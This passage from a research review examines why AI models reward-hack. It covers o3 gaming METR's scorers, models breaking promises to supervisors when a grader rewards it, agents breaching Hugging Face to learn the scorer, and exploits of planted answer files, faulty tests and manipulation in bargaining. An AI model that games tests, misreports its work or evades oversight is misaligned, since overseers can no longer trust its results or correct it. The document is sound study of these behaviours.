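Larger groups help, but they require more computing. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size from four to eight, accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 28.4 to 81.7 percent. They also tried giving every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, accuracy was then 73.8 percent. Fixed advantages should also keep an added bonus small, since a 0.01 bonus would move a wrong answer only from −1 to −0.99, but Nie and colleagues did not test bonuses.

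One popular alternative, which normalises each reward separately before adding them together, amplifies small rewards even more. A bonus of 0.01 then counts as much as a bonus of 1 in every group, including groups where the main reward varies. The models that Li, Woo and colleagues trained this way also sacrificed correctness.

The paper's own remedy is to give the second reward only to responses that have earned the main one. With a brevity bonus given this way, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 percent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0 percent when the two rewards were added. Its responses were also 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. If all eight rollouts fail, none can earn the bonus, so the division has nothing to enlarge. If all eight are correct, the division still enlarges the bonus, but a model can earn it only with a response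 that has passed the main check, so the protection depends on how reliable that check is.

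## Why trained agents pursue scores that bring them nothing

Normalisation can enlarge a small reward only during training, while rewards still change the model. Finished models still cheat for the scores they receive at run time, although these scores don't change them. A model that gets 100 percent on a programming test has the same weights afterwards as it would have had with a score of zero. Developers may later use the scores to decide which model to sell or how to train the next one, but the model that took the test gains nothing.

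### Tests that pay nothing

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes many cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and switched off a step needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user intended.

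An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and in about 30 percent of runs on another, RE-Bench. o3 stood to gain nothing from either collection, so the size of the reward can't explain the difference. METR points out that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench tasks, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder.

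METR also had people attempt its tasks, with a financial incentive to score well. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do so. But on this evidence, the models gamed the tests more than people did, even though only the people stood to gain anything from a high score.

There are at least three possible reasons for o3's behaviour. It may have carried over a habit that earned reward in training, followed an instruction to get a good score, or acted on a belief about what its grader (the person or program that judges its work) would reward.

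### Habits left over from training

OpenAI used a reward model that gave higher scores to responses mentioning goblins and similar creatures, and the model it trained learned to mention them. OpenAI then used such responses to train newer models, several of which also became fixated on creatures, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A model that mentions goblins to a user who asked for a recipe receives no reward for doing so.

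The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward generally strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this process need not make reward the agent's goal. The advantage calculations in the previous section fit this description, since they work whether or not the model represents reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose developers reward an agent for eating pizza. A reward optimiser would give up the pizza to press a button that delivered only the reward, while an agent that had only learned to pursue pizza would choose the pizza.

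*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearly true of a program that predicts the reward for each possible action and picks the highest. But in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan in this way. GRPO and similar methods for training language models are among these, so the objection doesn't refute Turner's argument about them.

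Cheating on tests doesn't refute the argument either. A model might mark every difficult test as "skip" because this earned reward in training, without ever reasoning about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives this example and calls such a habit a narrow learned heuristic.

If cheating is a habit, it should sometimes occur where it can't work. METR saw something like this in a task based on programming contests. o3 often wrote code to read the answers as if they were stored somewhere it could reach, but they weren't. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something o3 had learned by hacking in training, but said it was unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. The behaviour could also have come from misunderstanding the task.

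Çağatan and Zhao provide cleaner evidence that training produces such habits, because they tested the same four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, before and after training. Before training, all four scored near the minimum in the grid worlds, and their observed and hidden rewards did not diverge as they later did. After training in the world with the hazardous shortcut, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In the boat race, the two largest models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

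The habit was also hard to prevent. Çağatan and Zhao tried a prompt that asked the model to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe route as before.

Models that had no training in these worlds also took the shortcut, probably because it was the shortest path to the goal rather than because they were calculating how to score highest. The shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, but these models took it whether or not one was there. If they had been using the scoring rules to maximize their score, they would have taken the longer route when supervised.

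### Doing what the prompt asks

A model may cheat because it takes a prompt literally, as when the prompt asks for the highest possible score but the user wants good work. The grid worlds are evidence that this can't be the whole explanation, since Çağatan and Zhao's standard prompts gave the model no objective to obey.

Another test is to forbid cheating. METR added one of several instructions to the prompt for a programming task and ran o3 20 times with each. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95 percent, according to a table that MIRI reproduces. The difference is only three runs out of 20, so it could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often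 cheated when told not to.

Instructions worked better in a larger experiment by the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent with instructions not to cheat. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when the prompt forbade it.

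The fall from 33.0 to 8.5 percent seems to support the obedience explanation, but the strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. A model maximizing only its score would therefore also have had a reason to stop. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by forbidding cheating while making it clear that the scorer would not check for it, since only an obedient model would then stop.

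### Beliefs about the grader

A researcher asked a version of o3 from late in training for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a reward-seeking model usually behaves the same way as one that is trying to help the user.

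The researchers therefore made the two conflict. Stating the conflict in the prompt was unreliable, because models often recognised a test. One chose the users' preference over the grader's on the grounds that graders would reward this. Instead, the researchers trained the beliefs into the models in four steps:

1. Generate thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook pages in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer the opposite style.
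2. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

The documents described what graders and users preferred but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(users prefer f),

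where f is the first style and R is the share of programs written in it. If the first copy uses the style in 80 percent of programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. Fake documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

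| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A fixed habit of cheating would not explain this, and obedience would not explain it either, since the model had promised the supervisor not to use the tool.

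The researchers tested their method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, so learning to hack doesn't always make a model strongly reward-seeking.

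The o3 versions had no safety training and were not the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. The fake documents may have had side effects, since both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before.

These results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, that reward leaves behind only habits. Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about graders just as it can strengthen a taste for goblins. But the results don't show that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise finished the task and satisfied the grader, so the model didn't have to choose between them. Answering 4 is stronger evidence because it satisfied the grader and failed the user, but it is a single example the researchers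 chose.

Højmark and colleagues' definition also does not specify why a model follows the grader. The model might treat approval as an end in itself, or as a way to avoid further changes to its behaviour. A score that changes nothing could influence a model that mistakenly thought it was still in training.

Whether an agent cheats sometimes depends on other agents' behaviour as well as the grader's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

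Vaid also showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, which fits the idea that agents work out what the evaluator will allow. But most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected, which an agent trying only to pass would have no reason to do. Some of this copying must be imitation, or must happen because the example reminded agents of an option they had not considered.

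The effect carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. There, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

### Agents that looked for the scorer

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to do it mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

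The investigators inferred this from records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. They had other AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period and label every motive they found, which could be several per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
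| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI agents also assigned each one a main motive. For about 60 percent, it was understanding the scorer or getting its code, and for about 30 percent, it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The sample covers only agents that joined at the peak, and those that started the attack may have had other reasons. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does, so it is an imperfect guide to motive.

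Still, the findings fit the idea that beliefs about the grader drive some score-seeking. The agents thought that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents' belief was reasonable because it came from a research paper about the test.

Obedience is a less convincing explanation. METR's reviewers looked at between 10 and 30 records to see whether the agents understood that their behavior was unintended. The agents often did, and the reviewers found none that had concluded that cheating was part of the task.

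But some of these agents risked failing their own task to obtain information that would help other agents, so they were not simply maximising their own scores. In several cases the agent believed it had little chance of passing anyway, so the sacrifice was small, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

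### What else a model learns from hacking

Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study as evidence that training on open reward hacking also makes models misbehave more in situations unlike those in training.

Anthropic tried to correct the problem by training the model on people's judgements of ordinary conversations. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the model then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The article's explanation is that the model had learned to behave well when it sensed it was being watched. A simpler explanation is that training on conversations mostly taught the model how to behave in conversations.

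In another remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, and blatant misbehaviour almost disappeared. The exploit still earned as much reward, but the instruction changed what it meant. When a model hacks with permission, training strengthens the habit of doing something allowed, whereas training a model that hacks without permission may strengthen a more general willingness to break rules. The size of the training reward is therefore not enough to predict what a model will do later. Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting only a partial solution, because it can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

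A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding hacks in training. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. It also added a test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will cheat or say that it can't complete the task.

### The same scenarios with different models

If training leaves models with different habits and beliefs about graders, they should cheat at different rates on the same tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

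This is a nearly 80-fold difference on the same scenarios. In the model g = (b + s)/c, every agent faced the same nominal reward b, so the difference must come from s, the tendency to seek scores, or c, whatever holds the agent back. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

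Gray Swan didn't vary the size of the reward, so the comparison doesn't show that reward size is unimportant. A model that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs might cheat more or less if the score counted for more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such a model would cause bigger problems where the stakes are higher. That may be true, since the same act can do more harm there, but a test at one level of stakes can't show whether the model would cheat more often.

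The rates also don't show why the models differ. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat. A strongly reward-seeking model might also behave well because it recognises a test and predicts that the grader will reward honesty. And some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating may be carelessness. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

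Britain's AI Security Institute found a much narrower range of cheating rates among models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules as cheating, and didn't prompt any model to cheat. In 475 cybersecurity runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each figure could be off by about three points by chance, so the three OpenAI models can't be ranked. The automated monitor may also have missed some cases.

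The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that how much a model cheats depends strongly on training techniques, including training meant to make models behave well, and not on capability alone. A further study could measure the grader gap for each of the 20 models in Gray Swan's tracker. If models with large gaps also cheated most, the gap would provide the independent evidence about s that the simple model needs. If they didn't, narrow habits or weak restraint would be more likely causes.

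## Whether telling an agent that more is at stake changes its behaviour

Gray Swan tested all its models at a single level of stakes. The easiest way to raise the stakes is to add a sentence to the prompt that promises the model a reward if it succeeds or threatens to replace it if it fails. Several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and the sentence usually made little difference. Other changes, such as making the task harder, had clearer effects.

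### Exploits planted in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a test built from a collection of text games. The games include Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word, and Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. During each game, the model could also use a small simulated file system where the researchers had planted exploits.

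In the single-player games, the model might find a file containing the solution or notice a mistake in the game's source code. The Wordle program, for example, accepted words that were too short and filled in the missing letters from the secret word. In the two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions, and another let the model add text to what the opponent read each turn.

Because the researchers knew where every exploit was, a program could record whether a model had used one. But it couldn't determine why a model had opened a file. The Wordle prompt gave the model access to the file system and didn't forbid it to read anything there, so a model might come across the solution while exploring. Roth and colleagues concede this, but they also quote reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules and then decided to break them.

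In the main test, 12 models played each game in five runs of three games. A run counted as a hack if the model used an exploit in any of its three games. The hack rate averaged 17.2 percent and ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that often used one exploit did not necessarily use others. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Claude exploited mistakes in the source code more often (36 versus 28 percent).

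### Promises and threats

For the experiment on stakes, Roth and colleagues chose five models and three single-player games: Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They used three levels of what they call stress:

- At the low level, they only told the model to win.
- At the high level, they promised a reward for winning and a punishment for losing or making mistakes.
- At the "existential" level, they added that the model's existence depended on winning and that another model would replace it if it failed.

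Each model played each game 10 times at each stress level, for 30 runs per model at each level and 450 runs in total. The stress level had only a marginal effect on how often the models hacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under higher stress, which Roth and colleagues call counterintuitive and do not explain.

The two higher levels also included an instruction, absent from the low one, to win in as few turns as possible. Opening files did not count as a turn, so this instruction gave models an extra reason to look for the solution in them. That should have increased hacking, so it can't explain why two models hacked less. The threat to punish mistakes might explain the decrease, if those models treated breaking the rules as a mistake.

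A threat of shutdown also made little difference in a programming experiment. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. In each task, one test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. Five models attempted each task under three kinds of pressure, with and without a note that a human auditor would review their changes, for a total of 600 attempts.

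Ozer and Nti preregistered the prediction that pressure would increase cheating, but the effect was not significant after they corrected for testing several predictions. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent.

The researchers then explored the results for each kind of pressure separately. Among the three models that cheated, cheating was about as common with a threat of shutdown (67 percent of attempts) as with no pressure (68 percent). It rose to 86 percent when the researchers told the model that it had repeatedly failed and been criticised for it. Because this analysis was exploratory, the rise needs confirming. If it is real, it may have little to do with stakes, since being told of repeated failures also gives the model reason to think the honest approach doesn't work.

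Pressure did change what models said they would do. Ozer and Nti gave seven models hypothetical dilemmas at work, each with an honest option and a shortcut, at five levels of pressure. Each step up in pressure raised the odds of choosing the shortcut by 40 percent. Models chose it in 64 of 700 dilemmas when the researchers asked them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation, but in only 1 of 700 when they answered as themselves. The answers also predicted behaviour poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it cheated more than any of the other four models in the main programming experiment.

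### How small an effect the game experiment could detect

Suppose a model hacks in 30 percent of runs whatever the stakes. With 30 runs at each level, its rates at two levels could easily differ by up to 23 percentage points by chance. Combining the five models gives 150 runs per level and reduces this margin to about 10 points. Roth and colleagues would have needed about 1,400 runs per level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent.

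The experiment is good evidence that threats don't make a model that rarely cheats start cheating often, but it can't rule out an increase of a few percentage points. The decline in cheating for Claude and Gemini could also be due to chance.

In a parallel experiment with the same models, games and number of runs, Roth and colleagues added to the low-stress prompts an instruction to follow the rules or an explicit ban on hacking. Hack rates fell for all five models, so the sample was large enough to show the effect of a change in wording. If stakes have an effect, it is probably smaller than the effect of a prohibition.

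### Forbidding the exploit

Even an explicit prohibition did not end hacking in the games. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that gaming continued after they forbade the specific exploit available in each of their eight settings. It fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed without the prohibition. Gaming almost disappeared where a model could reach its sales quota by recording invalid sales, but fell much less in programming tasks with a faulty test. The researchers warn that developers usually don't know every possible exploit, so prohibitions in ordinary use would be vaguer and probably weaker.

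Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in a larger study, *BAITBENCH*. They asked seven agents to build statistical models that scored well on a public test. The data contained shortcuts that raised this score but failed on a hidden test. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it.

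Each agent made 90 attempts with an ordinary prompt and 90 with a warning against such shortcuts. The warning reduced the average hack rate only slightly, from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help.

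Yet Ozer and Nti eliminated cheating in their programming tasks by adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. None of the seven models they tried cheated in 280 attempts. They had originally told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. The new sentence made clear which instruction mattered more. In *BAITBENCH*, the agents still had to maximise the public score, so the warning conflicted with the stated goal. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a model's way of resolving contradictory instructions.

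A prohibition is also weaker when training rewards the exploit. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models on programming tasks with prompts that described three exploits. Some prompts asked for hacking and others forbade it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and models trained under them often hid or disguised the hacks in their written reasoning. We would expect this if training reinforces any hack that earns a reward, whatever the prompt said.

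### Harder tasks and easier exploits

Roth and colleagues also made the games harder in five steps. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled the sliding tiles more thoroughly. Each model played each game 10 times at each step. For most models and games, hacking rose steadily with difficulty.

A short calculation suggests why difficulty might matter so much. Let B be the value of winning, h the chance of winning honestly and c the cost of cheating, and suppose that the exploit always works. Cheating is worth it if

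(1 − h)B > c.

Cheating gains 0.1B in an easy game where h = 0.9 and 0.8B in a hard one where h = 0.2, which is eight times as much for the same prize.

By this formula, raising B eightfold should have the same effect as making the game that much harder. The models responded clearly to difficulty but hardly at all to promises and threats. One explanation is that the sentence did not change B. Another is that the models don't weigh gains against costs, and instead try the honest approach first and look for alternatives when it seems to be failing. Both explanations fit a Wordle game in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one guess left, judged that it was unlikely to deduce the word and then searched the system files.

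Prasad and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents hacked in 70.7 percent of attempts with 100 rows of data, 52.7 percent with 10,000 rows and 47.9 percent with 100,000, probably because more data makes an honest pattern easier to find. But difficulty doesn't always increase hacking. The lowest rate, 16.3 percent, was in a task where the answers were random and no honest method could beat guessing. That rate may be low partly because agents in this task often read the test answers, which the judges counted as hacking only if the final solution used them.

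Agents also hacked less when the exploit took more work. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle solution at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, they told the model where the solution file was. At the next, it had to list a folder's contents, and at the hardest, it had to find an encrypted file and a separate key.

Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when they knew where it was, and never at any other level. They may have taken being told its location as an invitation, so the 100 percent figure may overstate how willing they were to cheat. Still, listing a folder takes one command, so a very small increase in c was enough to stop both models.

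This also helps to explain why models that hack once tend to do it again. Three models played 20 sequences of ten Wordle games each and could remember the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. One explanation is that the model now knew where to find the answer, so hacking again took almost no effort. This is simpler than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". The model may also have been more likely to hack in those sequences from the start. Moving the file that contains the answer after every game would show how much of the repetition depends on remembering its location.

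### Stated and binding incentives

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared stated incentives, which a prompt only announces, with binding incentives, which are built into the payoffs. The study used 13,590 scenarios with six models and six tasks. It measured manipulation, meaning influencing somebody by distorting or withholding information. Manipulation overlaps with specification gaming but is not the same thing.

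In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to the value per token that each stated to the other. Each agent's true value was private. If an agent's true value is 1 and its opponent states 80, the agent gets about 1 token by being honest and 50 by also stating 80. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 from an agent's payoff if it misstated its value. In this example, lying raises the agent's payoff by about 49 with no penalty and lowers it by about 201 with the largest penalty. The incentive is binding because it changes which statement gives the highest payoff.

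The other five tasks used stated incentives. In the sales task, for example, a model answered a buyer's questions about a product. The prompt stated either that the model's performance was not tracked, that it earned 10 points per sale, or that it earned 100 points per sale and this was the main measure of its performance.

Zaman and colleagues varied the stakes, the difficulty of the task and its framing, which ranged from prompts that required honesty to prompts that permitted manipulation. They summarised the effect of each factor as a slope, which measures how much manipulation changes from one level of the factor to the next. They averaged the slopes over the six models ignoring their direction, so even random variation produces a number slightly above zero.

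| Task | Kind of incentive | Incentive slope | Larger of the two other slopes | Incentive slope as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Penalty in the payoffs | 0.250 | 0.112 (framing) | 223% |
| Rating candidates on a committee | Stated | 0.181 | 0.603 (difficulty) | 30% |
| Sorting an inbox | Stated | 0.079 | 0.104 (framing) | 76% |
| Sharing a village fund | Stated | 0.054 | 0.168 (framing) | 32% |
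| Debating a factual claim | Stated | 0.014 | 0.056 (difficulty) | 25% |
| Selling a product | Stated | 0.010 | 0.087 (difficulty) | 11% |

Zaman and colleagues conclude that stated incentives have no effect unless something in the task's structure backs them up. They support this by comparing slopes across tasks, although they also warn that slope sizes are not directly comparable between tasks. The last column avoids that problem by comparing slopes within each task. Bargaining still stands out because it is the only task in which the incentive mattered more than framing and difficulty.

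The committee task, in which a model secretly connected to one candidate rated all four, doesn't fit the conclusion. According to the appendix, Zaman and colleagues only told the model that it would earn points, or that its performance would be judged, based on how its candidate did. This is a stated incentive by their own definition, but they class it as binding because one candidate wins and the others lose. The incentive had a slope of 0.181.

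Results on the inbox task also varied between models, which the average does not show. The model sorted a manager's messages and, under the strongest incentive, was told that messages on a certain topic counted against its performance. Four models hardly responded to the incentive, with slopes between 0 and 0.042, but the slope was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4. For Grok 4, the stated incentive had slightly more effect than the framing.

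The committee and inbox incentives both gave the model new information about which actions would score well. Raising the points per sale from 10 to 100 gave it no such information, because it already had the goal of selling the product. As we saw for agents in training, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so an agent that only maximised points would behave the same at 10 points as at 100. Unchanged behaviour under larger stated rewards is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores rewards.

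However, the sales models did not simply maximise points. Even when the prompt permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model most sensitive to framing in three of the first five tasks, gave misleading or false answers to only 19 percent of the buyer's questions. Offering ten times as many points did little to reduce such restraint in the six models as a group.

The comparison between bargaining and the other tasks is confounded by a difference in incentives. The bargaining penalty applied to the lie itself, whereas most of the stated incentives rewarded success, which a model might also achieve honestly. A fairer comparison would be to announce a penalty of 100 points for each false answer in the sales task and see whether false answers declined.

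The bargaining penalty was only a number in the prompt, and the models lost nothing outside the game. The penalty seems to have worked because the models could calculate what they would gain by lying. The five models that reasoned before answering almost stopped lying when the penalty was 250. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that didn't reason first, barely changed its behaviour. With only one such model, we can't be sure that reasoning explains the difference.

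### Promised money

Three other studies promised models money or raised the sums at stake. They measured performance, effort or consistency rather than gaming, so they only show whether models respond to such incentives.

In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt. Accuracy was 68.1 percent when the prompt stated that there was no payment and 68.6 percent when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. With 3,680 answers per prompt, the promise of payment is unlikely to have changed accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

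The tasks left little room for extra effort to help. The models already scored at least 90 percent on four of the eight tasks, and the researchers capped the length of the models' reasoning, which may have limited performance on harder tasks such as sudoku. Belotti and colleagues argue that models have no effort to adjust, because each prompt starts a fixed computation and the model always performs as well as it can.

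Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models more than 1,300 small tasks with various sentences added at the start. When the sentence described the task as meaningless or too difficult to be worth trying, the models wrote shorter answers, and another language model rated their effort and performance lower. The wording of a prompt can therefore change how much work a model does.

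Nahum and colleagues found that a promise of $1,000 had mixed effects on models' effort and performance. The models did report being more motivated, and when they could choose between two tasks, they were more likely to choose the one with the $1,000. This fits the results on manipulation, since a reward can change which task looks better only when there is more than one to choose from. For all but one model, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it. The study tested only one amount, so we can't tell from it whether $1,000 works better than $1.

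In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between two investments in each of 25 rounds, and separately between themselves and another player. They scored how consistent the choices were with a stable set of preferences, where 1 is perfectly consistent. They then multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000.

Only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, changed substantially. Its score on the investment task fell from 0.980 at the original stakes to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 as the stakes rose. It may simply have had trouble with larger numbers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were perfectly consistent on this task at the original stakes, so higher stakes could not have improved their scores. Removing the payment rule from the prompt also made almost no difference.

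### Whether models believe the sentence

People in experiments usually expect to receive the money they are promised. A language model has no bank account, and a researcher who threatens to replace it if it loses at Wordle probably won't. If the model doesn't believe what it is told about the stakes, we can't tell from its behaviour how it would respond to a real change in them. The flat results for models may therefore have a different cause from the similar results in die-roll experiments with people.

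Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training beliefs about the grader into their models, and the late version of o3 changed its behaviour dramatically. But they varied which behaviour the grader rewarded, not the size of the reward. Researchers could adapt the method by training one copy of a model to believe that an exploit earns a small bonus and another to believe it earns a large one.

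A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Published safety experiments often include threats of replacement, so a model that reads one might suspect a test and behave better. That could explain why Claude and Gemini hacked less under higher stress. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely voiced such suspicions in their tests, but they regard this as a lower bound, because a model may not write down everything that influences it and companies often publish only a summary of its reasoning or none at all. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave.

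Models can also respond strongly to a sentence for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Ozer and Nti asked seven models to choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about pressure multiplied the rate at which the models discounted later payments by 2.8 in a fresh conversation, and by 12.6 when a model had already answered the questions once. The pressure was the same in both cases, but a repeated question can suggest that the person asking wants a different answer.
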